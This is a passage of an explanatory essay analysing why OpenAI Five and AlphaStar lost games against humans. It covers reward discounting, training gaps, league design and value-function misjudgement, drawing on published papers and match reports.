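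In an online discussion thread about the August games, the pseudonymous writer gwern reported, from a tweet by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, that rewards were now set to halve over 14 minutes. That half-life would give a horizon of about 20 minutes, and a win 45 minutes away would keep 11% of its weight. But Berner and colleagues give 14 minutes as the horizon at the end of the whole training run, so somebody probably confused a half-life with a horizon. The discount factor in August 2018 was therefore most likely 1 − 1/6300, the same as at the end of training.

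### Two defeats in Vancouver

In 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its exhibition games at The International, the yearly Dota 2 championship, held that year in Vancouver. On August 22 it lost to paiN Gaming, a mostly Brazilian team that had taken part in the tournament. The game lasted around 51 minutes according to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), or 52 minutes and 29 seconds according to the later list in Berner and colleagues. The next day OpenAI Five lost in 45 minutes to a team of Chinese star players, which PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) calls Big God.

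The bots finished the first game with 45 kills to paiN's 41, according to Synced's *Revenge of the Nerds! Humans Beat Bots at Dota 2 International* (2018). The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* reports that they began to dominate the fights and collect more gold about a third of the way in. But they did not press their advantage, and their towers gradually fell. In the last battle paiN killed every bot and then quickly destroyed the exposed Ancient.

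The reporters also noticed plainer mistakes. The bots lingered outside the lair of Roshan, a strong monster that a team can kill for a valuable item, and cast powerful spells when few enemies were near.

The kill count for the second game is less certain. Packt Hub, a technology site, says the bots had more kills than both human teams but gives no figures. A commenter in gwern's thread also recalls that the bots had more kills, but says the Chinese team controlled most of the middle and end of the game.

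Dota 2 has no army to count, and kills are a poor measure of strength. Gold is the closest thing to a material lead because it buys the items that make heroes stronger. Synced reports that the bots had a slight economic edge in the middle of the first game, but PC Gamer reports that across the two games they very rarely matched the humans in gold earned over time. So although the bots won many fights before losing the buildings, they probably weren't the stronger side when they lost.

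OpenAI wrote that the bots kept a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, but did not explain how it judged this. The bots had an output that forecast their chance of winning, but Brockman, whom gwern quotes, said this output had got worse and was unreliable at the tournament, likely because the team had stopped training it.

### Could the bots see past 14 minutes?

Susan Zhang, a software engineer on the project, said that the bots had no mechanism to "plan" for more than 14 minutes at a time, and that this "definitely contributes to the lack of long term strategy". TechRadar (2018) quoted her in an article that draws on a report in Wired.

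This is too strong as a description of how discounting works. A reward's weight falls gradually with distance, with no cutoff at minute 14. A reward 13 minutes away keeps 40% of its weight, and one 15 minutes away keeps 34%.

The training procedure can also pass information back over much longer stretches than the 34-second pieces in which it receives the game. Most pieces end long before anyone wins, so at the end of each one, the value function's estimate stands in for the rewards still to come. If the value function has learned that a certain position at minute 44 is lost, positions half a minute earlier that lead to it get lower estimates too. Over many games, the correction works its way back to minute 43, minute 42 and so on. Each step back still multiplies the defeat's weight by the discount factor γ, so after 45 minutes only 4% of it remains.

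Shaped reward makes up for some of the loss. If a bot can earn points for destroying a tower in five minutes, and doing so also makes a win more likely, it doesn't have to look 45 minutes ahead. It can follow a plan that lasts the whole game without giving the end much weight, provided that the events it is rewarded for lead to victory.

Berner and colleagues also tried training without these intermediate points, rewarding only the result and lengthening the horizon to an hour. To their surprise, the bot learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently. It reached 155 on a rating scale where random play scores 0 and the hand-written bot about 100, though it needed much more practice than a bot with shaped reward. After watching its games, the researchers thought it played less effectively at the beginning and had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. This is what one would expect if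 bots learn little about their first moves from a distant result.

The defeats in Vancouver don't fit this pattern well. If a short horizon had been the main problem, the bots should have been weakest in the opening, when the end of the game was furthest away. But by OpenAI's account, they still had a good chance of winning until between minutes 20 and 35. Given the lengths of the two games, the end was then 10 to 31 minutes away, so the defeat still had 49% of its full weight at 10 minutes and 11% at 31.

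Zhang could reply, possibly correctly, that the later trouble began with early choices, such as fighting when the bots should have been collecting gold. But her colleague Jonathan Raiman had nearly the opposite concern, telling Synced that the bot might have earned less gold in the early game because it favored long-term goals over short-term reward.

At least one mistake can't be explained by the horizon, because the points at stake were seconds away. The commenter in gwern's thread describes a fight around minute 40 of the second game that left all five bots but only one human alive. The bots could have attacked the barracks together, and a barracks carries more points than any other building in the published reward. Instead, two bots chased the surviving human while three attacked the buildings, and the humans paid to revive their heroes and drove those three back. The description comes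 from one anonymous viewer, but anyone with the recording can check it.

Discounting would matter just as little in the invented base race from earlier, where the defeat comes 24 seconds after the last moment to turn back. With a horizon of 14 minutes, the defeat keeps 97% of its weight. A bot like OpenAI Five could still lose that race, but discounting would not be the cause.

### Couriers, line-ups and too little practice

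According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five played under an easier rule until August 18, four days before the tournament's first game. Each hero had its own invulnerable courier, while the normal game gives the whole team a single courier that enemies can kill. The extra couriers kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could attack without going home to recover. Raiman speculated that the bots might not have fully adapted to having a single courier.

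OpenAI did not believe that the courier change caused the defeats, and some evidence supports this view. On August 9, when the old rule still applied, the bots lost two of three games to Team Secret, then the fourth-ranked team on the professional circuit. Top players could therefore beat the bots even when they had the extra couriers. The change may still have hurt the bots. Mike Cook, a games and AI researcher quoted by TechRadar, found them much less aggressive than before. The developers had also moved to a new version of Dota 2 on August 17 and, along with the courier change, removed some inputs that Berner and colleagues call "cheating" observations. Two games are too few to separate the effects of these changes.

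The heroes were also chosen differently. In Vancouver a third party picked the line-ups, whereas the bots had drafted their own heroes in most of their earlier serious games. A bad line-up can lose them a game. OpenAI (2018) reported that at a public match on August 5, the bots won two games and then lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for them.

But OpenAI Five won all three later games that Berner and colleagues list with line-ups from Vancouver. Two were against Team Lithium, a professional team, in October 2018, and one was against SG Esports in January 2019. Both Lithium games took more than 48 minutes, while a third game against Lithium, with drafted heroes, took less than 32. So the line-ups may have made winning harder, although Lithium and SG Esports may also have been easier opponents than those in Vancouver.

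Right after the defeats, OpenAI attributed them to insufficient training, unfixed bugs, and the remaining hand-written parts of the bot, which it said had to be removed. It did not mention the horizon. Raiman said most of the team had beforehand put the chance of winning the first game at only 30 to 40%.

### The same bot eight months later

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two games lasting 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI attributed the improvement since Vancouver to training with eight times as much computing. The bot had now played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, up from about 10,000, and the new version won 99.9% of its games against the version that played at The International.

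Berner and colleagues list more than a dozen changes besides more practice. One large change came on August 26, three days after the second defeat, when they doubled the size of the network's memory layer. This increased the whole network from 44 million adjustable numbers to 157 million. They later gave it better information about the game and let it decide when to pay to revive a hero. If the two versions play under the newer rules, the comparison also favours the newer one, because the older one never trained on those rules.

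However, two possible causes of the August defeats had not changed when the bot beat OG. Hand-written code still bought the items and steered the courier, so removing it was not necessary for winning. The horizon was also the same in the defeats and the victories, if it had already reached 14 minutes in Vancouver. Berner and colleagues describe a steady rise to 14 minutes, with no later drop, and list no higher value.

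They also tested the horizon directly. They took a skilled bot trained with a three-minute horizon, continued its training with several different horizons, including the original for comparison, and measured how often each new version beat the starting bot. Longer horizons gave better results up to 12 minutes, the longest they tried, although each further increase helped less. So Zhang was right that a short horizon makes a bot worse, other things being equal. Because the experiment stopped short of 14 minutes, it can't show how much OpenAI Five would have gained from an even longer horizon.

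Rerun is better evidence of how much the last few minutes of the horizon matter. It trained for two months under the final rules and with the final network, using about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computing. Its horizon never exceeded six minutes, at which a win 45 minutes away has less than a thousandth of its weight. Yet it won over 98% of its games against the version of OpenAI Five that had beaten OG, the world champions. Both players were bots, and Rerun might have had weaknesses that only people would find. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a 14-minute horizon was too short for beating professionals.

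The evidence therefore favours too little training, and probably too small a network, over the reach of the reward as the explanation for the defeats. The bot's style of play also supports this explanation. Berner and colleagues recall that early in training it preferred large fights to collecting resources. It won quickly if it got ahead, but otherwise it couldn't recover and lost long games, often of more than 45 minutes. Later versions avoided fights when they were behind and gathered resources instead. Berner and colleagues don't date this change, but the earlier style sounds a lot like that of the team that won its fights against paiN and lost the game.

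### What the bot forecast against OG

By 2019 the forecast of the winner was working again, and Berner and colleagues published how it changed during the first game against OG. The bots' predicted chance of winning fell about five minutes in, when the humans killed several of their heroes in quick succession. At about minute 18 the bots killed three human heroes in a row and gathered in the middle of the map. Their predicted chance of winning rose to 95%, and the game lasted another 20 minutes.

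The researchers trained this forecast without any discount. In the last piece of a game, its target was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In every earlier piece, the target was the network's own forecast at the end of that piece, so the result could influence forecasts throughout the game without losing weight in the earlier ones. The researchers also had different versions of Rerun forecast the same game. An early, weak version could already recognize, to some extent, which situations lead to a win. Later versions made forecasts close to those of the bot that had played the game, even though they had learned from separate training games.

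The network could thus hold information about a result well over 14 minutes away. Before a game began, it also estimated the bots' chances of winning from the heroes alone. When OG picked its first hero, that estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%. A drafting program used such estimates to choose the bots' heroes. Once play started, though, the bots' actions came from the policy, which had learned from the discounted reward, rather than from the forecast.

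A single win also can't show whether the forecast is right in the positions that matter most here, where a team leads in kills but is about to lose. The games in Vancouver would have been a good test, but the output wasn't working, so nobody knows whether the bots' 45 kills against paiN made them rate a losing position as a winning one.

From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let the public play against its Dota 2 bot. Berner and colleagues wanted to find out whether people could beat it repeatedly with unusual play. The bot won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of these wins, the humans quit early, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, the bot still won 99.0%.

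Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. According to Brockman, quoted by PCGamesInsider.biz, players worked together to catalogue every weakness but found none of the easy tricks that defeat hand-written bots. Berner and colleagues do not say how the 29 teams won or whether the bots were ahead in kills or gold when they lost.

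## Situations that training did not produce: AlphaStar against people

DeepMind did not discount AlphaStar's reward for winning, so in training a defeat 20 minutes away counted as much as one a second away. AlphaStar still lost games through mistakes that a much weaker human would avoid. In one game it kept marching its whole army home to deal with two raiders, and in another it kept rebuilding a kind of army that its opponent had already beaten. Its training had probably produced few situations like these, although DeepMind designed much of the training to prevent gaps in what AlphaStar had experienced.

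### Imitation first, then a reward for the result

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of the AlphaStar version that played on the public ladder. Training began with 971,000 replays of games by the top 22% of human players. For each race, a network learned to predict the human player's next action. It then trained on 16,000 games that very strong players had won.

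The researchers also extracted a summary of the player's strategy from each replay. It listed the first 20 units and buildings in order, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network usually received this summary as an input, so it learned to carry out many strategies on request. The researchers left the summary out in a tenth of cases, and the network had to choose a strategy itself, as it later did on the ladder.

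AlphaStar then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The researchers did not discount this reward, because they wanted it to reflect the real goal of winning. The reward horizon therefore had no limit, so a short horizon can't explain AlphaStar's failures.

Vinyals and colleagues introduced a new method for dividing the credit for a result among the bot's actions. It gives each action a return G, calculated as follows:

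G_t = r_t + G_(t+1) if the next action was at least as good as expected

G_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) otherwise

V is the value function's estimate. Suppose AlphaStar makes a good attack at minute 8, then makes a blunder at minute 12 that loses the game. With only the first line, the attack would be counted as part of the reason for the defeat. The second line stops the calculation at the blunder and uses the estimated value of the position just before it. In a test against fixed opponents, this method raised the win rate from 73% to 82%. But if the value function rates a position too highly, the method gives too much credit to the actions that led there.

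The researchers also picked a summary from a human replay and gave AlphaStar extra reward for making the same things in the same order. Each type of extra reward applied with a probability of 25%. They penalized the bot whenever its choices drifted from those of the imitation network.

AlphaStar got no extra reward for making more soldiers than the human did, or for killing more. In the base race that Liu describes, it therefore wasn't using its soldiers to collect points for units or kills, as a bot trained with the microRTS reward might have been.

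The earlier version that played in December 2018 and January 2019 also learned mostly from undiscounted results. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in a public question session that one agent was an exception. It got 1 point for a win, or 2 if it had also built at least one disruptor, a Protoss unit that damages groups of enemies. This agent might have delayed a win until it had a disruptor, but it couldn't gain anything from a draw.

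### A league that looks for weaknesses

A known defect of plain self-play is that a bot can forget how to beat older opponents as it learns to beat its latest one. DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (October 2019) explains this with rock-paper-scissors. A bot that favours rock meets a copy that learns paper. The bot then learns scissors and eventually returns to rock. It beats its latest opponent at each step but makes no lasting progress.

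DeepMind's answer was a league of 12 learning agents and frozen earlier versions of them. Three of the learning agents, one for each race, were main agents, which DeepMind later entered on the ladder. The main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and half against frozen versions from the whole league. They played the remaining 15% against old opponents they could no longer beat and agents that had exposed their weaknesses.

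A main agent met difficult opponents more often than easy ones. If it wins a share w of its games against a frozen opponent B, the chance of drawing B as its next opponent is

P(B) = f(w_B) / Σ f(w_C), where f(w) = (1 − w)^p

and the sum runs over all candidates C. The number p controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and there are three candidates, against which the agent wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games. It then plays the easiest one about 1% of the time, the middle one 23% and the hardest one 76%.

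The other nine agents were exploiters. Three were main exploiters, which trained only to beat the current main agents. Once one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league kept a frozen copy and the exploiter started again from the imitation network. The other six were league exploiters, which looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen opponents.

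Vinyals and colleagues measured what these parts contributed in smaller experiments with one map and only Protoss players. On their rating scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, and the game's built-in bots are rated 418 at the very easy level and 603 at the elite level.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
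| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human builds to follow | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

Without human data, the bot stayed well below the very easy opponent. Starting from imitation helped, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points without the penalty that kept the bot close to human play. DeepMind's explanation is that some strategies are easier to improve than others, so a bot left to itself concentrates on those and neglects the rest, which then look even worse because it no longer practises them.

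The exploiters added another 284 rating points. By the researchers' formula for league ratings, a player with that lead wins about 67% of its games. The bot also forgot more when it trained with plain self-play. Its win rate against the earlier version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% when half its training games were against selected older versions.

Doubling the number of actions AlphaStar was allowed lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that it may have spent its training refining fights instead of learning varied strategies. The Rock Paper Shotgun interview *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes the same effect. Before the limits were introduced, AlphaStar often favoured a single kind of unit and ended the game with one perfectly executed attack. Its strategies soon became more varied afterwards. If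 perfect control wins most games early, the bot gets little practice in the later stages.

### Ninety games on the ladder

The final version won 61 of its 90 ladder games, and its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Wins against Protoss | Wins against Terran | Wins against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
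| Zerg | 5,835 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

If the base race Liu describes was the Zerg agent's game 26, it was one of the agent's five losses to Terran players.

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and its opponents did not know they were facing a bot. As Vinyals and colleagues note, these games do not measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. A player who happened to find a weakness usually could not play AlphaStar again to exploit it.

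### The raids that brought the army home

In December 2018, the early version won all five of its games against each of two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on the same map, and AlphaStar could see everything in view of its units without moving a camera. For a live rematch on January 24, 2019, DeepMind used a new agent that had to move a camera as people do. MaNa won that game, the humans' only win in 11, according to *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019).

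In The Escapist's account of the decisive part of the game, AlphaStar's large army was on its way to MaNa's base when he flew a couple of units into AlphaStar's base. They could do some damage but were no serious threat, yet the whole army turned back. MaNa flew his units out as it arrived, waited until it had set off again, and returned. He repeated this until his own army was large enough to win.

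Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) says instead that MaNa used Stalkers, a basic Protoss ground unit, as the lure. This is probably a misreading. Forum posters who discussed the game say the lure was a warp prism, a flying transport, and the commentator Synced quotes on Stalkers "continually coming back and forth" may well have been describing AlphaStar's army.

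AlphaStar misjudged the threat from two raiders and gave up an attack that might have ended the game. According to The Escapist, it would have done better to leave a few defenders at home, construct defensive buildings, shoot down the raiders with one or two flying units, or continue the attack. Similarly, the bot in the invented base race wins by sending only part of its army home.

AlphaStar also misjudged what units MaNa would have later. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a news item on a StarCraft site, reports that MaNa beat its massed Stalkers with careful scouting and an army of Immortals, heavy walkers that do well against Stalkers. MaNa said in the question session that AlphaStar was so convinced it could win with basic units that it made almost nothing else.

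The repetition looks foolish because a person would notice the pattern after two or three raids. AlphaStar's network stops learning when training ends. It has a memory of the current game, so in principle it could have learned during training to change its response after several raids, but only if doing so had won games. A forum poster under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* observed that AlphaStar did respond to the warp prism, but the problem was that it always responded in the same way.

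### Camera, training time or an old flaw

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) gives three possible explanations for the defeat: the agent couldn't cope with the camera, it had trained too little, or all the agents had flaws that a good player could find within a few games. Korzekwa mainly suspects the camera and the short training, but finds the third explanation hard to dismiss.

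There is good evidence that the camera made AlphaStar weaker. In a later test, a network trained only by imitation beat the elite built-in bot in 96% of games without the camera and 87% with it. Korzekwa also thought the agent in the rematch was less willing to split its army and worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map. In December, AlphaStar had attacked from several sides at once to great effect. TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits for the ladder version, said that when he attacked in several places, AlphaStar with the camera "doesn't always catch everything at the same time".

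This could explain why the army moved as one block, but it explains less well why the army returned to base at all, since AlphaStar evidently noticed every raid. The Escapist's account also doubts that the camera decided the game.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), posted on the day of the rematch, reports that the new agent trained for seven days, half as long as the league had run. Korzekwa points out that the agents that played TLO also trained for about seven days, and lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But the comparison may be unfair to the new agent, which trained against the existing league and so faced strong opponents from the beginning. DeepMind also rated it almost as high as an agent without the camera.

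But that rating came from an internal leaderboard, so a weakness against raids would not have lowered it if none of the other agents raided as MaNa did. The December agents may have had the same weakness without anyone noticing, because MaNa and TLO met a different agent in each game and could not try a tactic twice against the same agent. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, said it was hard to tell whether the weakness came from the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents.

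Running the December agents against the same raids would distinguish between the explanations. For now, the camera probably made the mistake more damaging, but a gap in training better explains why the agent kept responding the same way.

### Shut in by its own factories

AlphaStar made a different kind of mistake in the 2019 ladder games. In one game between two Terran players, it trapped its new units by surrounding them with its own factories. AlphaStar destroyed one of the buildings instead of lifting a factory to let the units out, then started rebuilding it before they had left.

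Forum readers matched a video of this game to one of the replays that DeepMind had published, game 42 of the Terran agent. The agent had completed 27 of its 44 days of training, so the game doesn't prove that the final version would do the same. But that version already ranked in the top 0.5% of players.

Here AlphaStar misjudged how its own buildings changed the map. Its opponent did not create the situation, so a better training partner might not have helped. The position of one building seldom decides a game, so winning or losing teaches the bot little about where to put it. Only the whole arrangement matters, and it comes from many separate decisions. Some viewers concluded that AlphaStar did not reason about causes.

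Other players reported similar behaviour. Korzekwa looked at replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar, and describes an opponent that blocked itself into its own base, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and kept using tactics that weren't working. These players identified the bot by its habits, mainly that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts people use to select units. Some may have misidentified it, and it isn't clear which version each of them played.

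In one of these games, Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, beat an opponent that lifted its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost. He concluded from the replay that the opponent was AlphaStar. Like the much weaker Terran bot of 2017, this agent behaved as if it had learned the victory rule, under which a player with a building left has not lost. It could also have copied the habit from people, who do the same in lost games.

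In the base race that Liu describes, AlphaStar played Zerg, whose buildings cannot fly. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race, so the Zerg network could not use anything the Terran network had learned about keeping its last building alive. The Zerg network would have had to learn on its own that it could put up a cheap building in a far corner.

### The army that Serral outgrew

At BlizzCon 2019, Blizzard's yearly convention, AlphaStar played five games against Serral, the 2018 world champion, who plays Zerg. It won four and lost the one it played as Terran. According to a detailed account that a viewer posted online, AlphaStar made only units that are good against an early Zerg attack in that game, and when Serral's stronger late units began to destroy its armies, it kept making the same units until it lost.

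This time AlphaStar misjudged the opponent's later army. The viewer's explanation is that the Zerg agents in the league relied on early attacks and never learned to play a long game, so the Terran agent never had to learn to beat a late Zerg army. He believed this made AlphaStar weaker against human Zerg players in general.

The ladder results don't support the general claim. AlphaStar's Protoss agent won 10 of 12 games against Zerg players, and its Terran agent won 10 of 15, a better record than it had against either of the other races. But the samples are small, and most ladder opponents were weaker than Serral. A gap in the late game would show only against players who reached that stage with a strong economy. The Zerg agent had the lowest rating of the three, which fits the explanation.

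Serral didn't have his own equipment or time to warm up, so AlphaStar's 4–1 win probably overstates its strength. A commenter in the same discussion says that another player at the event won seven of ten games against AlphaStar and had largely worked out its habits by the end. This is only one person's report, but it describes the kind of repeated play that the ladder test left out.

### Why an opponent has to force the lesson

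A bot trained by self-play learns to counter a tactic only if it loses games to that tactic. Suppose raids like MaNa's appear in one training game out of 10,000, and countering them raises the bot's chance of winning that game by 50 percentage points. Learning the counter then improves its overall win rate by 0.005 percentage points, far too little to distinguish from chance. If the league instead includes an opponent that raids in half its games, and the bot plays a tenth of its games against that opponent, the same counter adds 2.5 points, 500 times as much.

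The league can create this pressure only after some agent learns to raid well, and the first attempts at a new tactic usually fail. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a bot that fights well with ground units. If it tries flying units before it can control them, it loses more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. The bot is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to use flying units well.

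Human games already contain such steps, which is why they mattered so much in the experiments. But the summaries that AlphaStar followed record what people built, not how they raided a base or when they turned back to defend one, so they preserve the variety of armies in training better than the variety of situations. The penalty for departing from human play covers more behavior, but the imitation network it relies on is least reliable where there are few human examples.

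DeepMind tested the main agents against 17 strategies that it had kept out of the league, such as building defensive cannons next to the enemy's base or making flying units early. The share of these that the main agents could beat rose steadily during training. This is good evidence that the league made AlphaStar harder to surprise with an unusual opening, but we can infer little from it about rare positions at the end of a game.

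Base races are particularly hard to cover in training, and even a league full of exploiters could leave the main agents unprepared for them. An exploiter's goal is to beat the main agents in more than 70% of its games, and an early rush is a much more direct way to do that than falling behind and then racing to destroy buildings. A base race is usually a last resort that might save a few lost games, but not enough for an exploiter to reach its goal.

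AlphaStar had many examples of the victory rule itself. Vinyals said in the question session that the bot could not surrender yet. If this was also true of the later version, league games that had a winner ended when the loser's last building was destroyed, unlike most games between people. AlphaStar would have seen this ending millions of times. But the winner presumably had the larger army in nearly all of those games, so they rarely showed whether the buildings or the armies decide the result.

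### What the professionals thought of its judgement

Despite these failures, AlphaStar often played well. TLO called the final version "very skilled at assessing its strategic position" and said it knew exactly when to fight and when to retreat. He is a co-author of the research paper, so he wasn't an independent judge, but he had also played against AlphaStar many times. In the same DeepMind post, MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

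The victories of December 2018 are weaker evidence of judgement. DeepMind attributed them to better decisions rather than faster clicking. Korzekwa measured AlphaStar's actions in fights and found that in every win against MaNa it reached almost 500 a minute or more for at least five seconds, without wasted clicks. He found no professional who clearly exceeded 400 to 450 in combat, and he concludes that speed substantially influenced the result. A bot with such control can rightly accept a fight that would be a mistake for a person, so it can win without planning further ahead.

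DeepMind limited the ladder version of AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds. This limit makes AlphaStar's 61 wins and TLO's praise better evidence that it could usually distinguish good fights from bad ones, though it may not have been able to do so in positions it had rarely encountered.

AlphaStar's forecast of the result could help settle this for the MaNa game. DeepMind published a visualisation of one of the December games that showed how the forecast changed during play. A member of the public asked for the same visualisation of the game MaNa won, to see what the forecast was while AlphaStar's army walked back and forth. Vinyals replied that the team hadn't looked at it yet.

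## When a bot misjudges who is winning

A bot's value function is its trained estimate of its chance of winning. If the value function gives too much weight to the army, the policy learns from that mistake, and the bot can lose even with the larger army. AlphaStar's estimates for the games it lost this way don't seem to be public. Researchers have examined other programs more closely and found one that put its chance of winning above 99% just before it lost.

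### Why the estimate leans on the army

In the simplest method, the training program takes positions from finished games and labels each one with the result z, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It then adjusts the value function V to make the average squared error as small as possible:

error = average of (z − V(s))²

If the network gives the same estimate to a set of positions, its error is smallest when that estimate equals the share of them that the bot went on to win.

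The following figures are invented. Suppose training produces a million positions in which the bot's army is three times the size of the opponent's. Of these, 999,900 are ordinary, and the bot wins 98% of them. In the other 100, the bot is losing a base race, and it wins only 10%. A network that estimates the chance of winning from army size alone will give about 98% for every position. This estimate is nearly perfect for the ordinary positions but 88 percentage points too high for the base races.

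Learning to recognise races would cut the network's average squared error by only 0.4%, and it has just 100 examples to learn from. If one position in 100 were a race, learning to recognise them would cut the error by 27%, and the network would probably learn to do so in training. The shortcut therefore persists only where exceptions to it are very rare.

The right estimate also depends on who is playing. A value function estimates the bot's chance of winning if it keeps playing as usual against opponents like those in training. In the base race that Liu describes, AlphaStar had a population of 135 against 38. A low estimate could have been correct for AlphaStar even if a careful person would have won from that position, and so could a high one against league opponents that never hid a building.

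### How well material predicts the winner

Games between people give some idea of how good the shortcut is. Erickson and Buro (2014), in *Global State Evaluation in StarCraft*, took 391 games of the original StarCraft from amateur ladders, all between two Protoss players, and recorded the position every ten seconds. They fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each difference between the players by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum s into a probability:

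P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The table shows how often the model picked the right winner. A coin toss would score 50%.

| What the model used | Minutes 0–5 | Minutes 5–10 | Minutes 10–15 | After minute 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and unspent resources | 54.4% | 57.8% | 63.0% | 64.2% |
| Number of each kind of unit and building | 52.0% | 57.8% | 66.7% | 66.5% |
| Map coverage | 51.3% | 55.2% | 61.5% | 71.4% |
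| All of these, plus measures of skill | 53.8% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 72.6% |

Map coverage is the share of the walkable map on which a player has at least one unit. Late in the game, it predicted the winner better than the full count of units and buildings did. But coverage isn't independent of material. Erickson and Buro point out that a player with good coverage usually has a strong army and a good economy.

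The advantage is also uncertain. The model with unit counts tended to overfit, meaning it learned chance patterns in the training games. In a second test with more training data, counts and coverage both scored 64.0% for minutes 15 to 20. That test left out everything after minute 20, when the winner is often easier to see, so overfitting may explain only part of the drop.

A model of this form can't represent StarCraft's rule that a player with no buildings loses. It adds up weighted differences, so enough extra units can make up for having no buildings. Suppose the weights are 0.1 for each unit and 0.3 for each building (also invented). When the bot in the constructed base race loses its last building, it has 28 more units than its opponent and one fewer building. The sum is 2.5, so the model gives the bot a 92% chance of winning a game it has just lost. A neural network can represent the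 rule, but it has to learn it from examples.

Researchers can remove those examples when they clean their data. The replay files did not always name the winner, so in unclear cases Erickson and Buro went by which player had left the game first. They threw out 25 games in which the game's own score favoured the presumed loser. This was reasonable, because they had seen players who were obviously winning appear to give up. But the filter would also remove a game in which the player with the higher score lost a base race. A value function trained on the remaining games would then overestimate how reliably material predicts the winner.

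Vinyals and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the winner of a StarCraft II game from the map and a player's statistics. It did no better than chance before minute 2 and was right 65% of the time by minute 15. They note that even professional commentators, who can see everything, often pick the wrong player. In *MSC*, Wu, Zhang and Huang (2017) measured how their network's accuracy changed over the course of a game. In games between two Terran players, it was right 52.9% of the time in the first quarter, 64.2% in the third and 79.7% in the last.

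Białecki, Jakubowska and colleagues (2022), in *SC2EGSet*, used economic data from tournament games, including the resources a player had lost and destroyed. At minute 15, their models predicted the winner correctly 67% to 70% of the time. Ferenczi, Newbury and colleagues (2024), in *Carefully Structured Compression*, had over 900,000 games, most from the public ladder. At minute 15 of the public games, their best network was right 75.9% of the time when given one player's view of the game, and 82.0% when given both sides. In tournament games, these figures were 69.4% and 80.6%.

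So a bot that can't see through the fog of war will probably sometimes misjudge who is ahead, however well it has learned. The studies can be compared only roughly because they used different games and inputs. Ferenczi and colleagues also warn that any figure for minute 15 depends on how many games are about to end, since prediction gets much easier near the finish.

Even with both sides visible, about one prediction in five was wrong at minute 15. These averages include many nearly even positions, because ladders match players of similar strength. Material is a much clearer guide when a bot has three times the enemy's army. Whether training corrects the shortcut depends on how often a lead that large fails, which can't be worked out from these accuracies.

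### A bot that planned past its own defeat

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes a bot whose forecasts people could read step by step. The bot plays Tug of War, a small strategy game the researchers made with the StarCraft II engine. The map has two lanes, and each player has one base in each lane. Every 30 seconds, both players choose a lane and buy buildings there, which produce soldiers for every later wave. The soldiers march down their lane automatically and attack whatever they meet. There are three kinds of soldier, and each kind beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors.

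The first player to destroy either of the opponent's bases wins. If all four bases survive 40 waves, the player who owns the weakest one loses. The total number of soldiers is therefore an unreliable sign of who is winning, because a player with more soldiers overall can still lose a base in the lane where they have too few.

The bot had three learned parts. A transition model predicted the position 30 seconds later from the current position and both players' purchases, an action ranker selected purchases worth considering, and a value function estimated the chance of winning. A fixed search procedure combined them, considering 20 purchases by the bot and 10 by the opponent, then 5 and 3 for the following wave, for a total of 3,000 possible positions one minute ahead. The value function rated these positions, and the bot chose the purchase that rated highest assuming the opponent made the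 most damaging reply.

The reward was 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. After two days of self-play, the researchers thought the bot was probably better than most people with some experience of the game.

Five of the people who built the system then spent about four hours in total looking for mistakes in its search trees. They collected 13 games that the bot had lost to other bots from its training. They concentrated on moments just before its estimated chance of winning suddenly dropped, and on decisions where the estimates varied a lot between purchases. They learned little from the early decisions, since nearly every purchase looked equally good.

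In one tree, the transition model predicted that the bot's lower base would have almost no health left at decision 26, meaning the game was over. The search continued anyway. The transition model produced a position for decision 27, and the value function gave the bot some chance of winning from it. The search then carried this chance back to the purchase that led there and ranked the purchase too highly.

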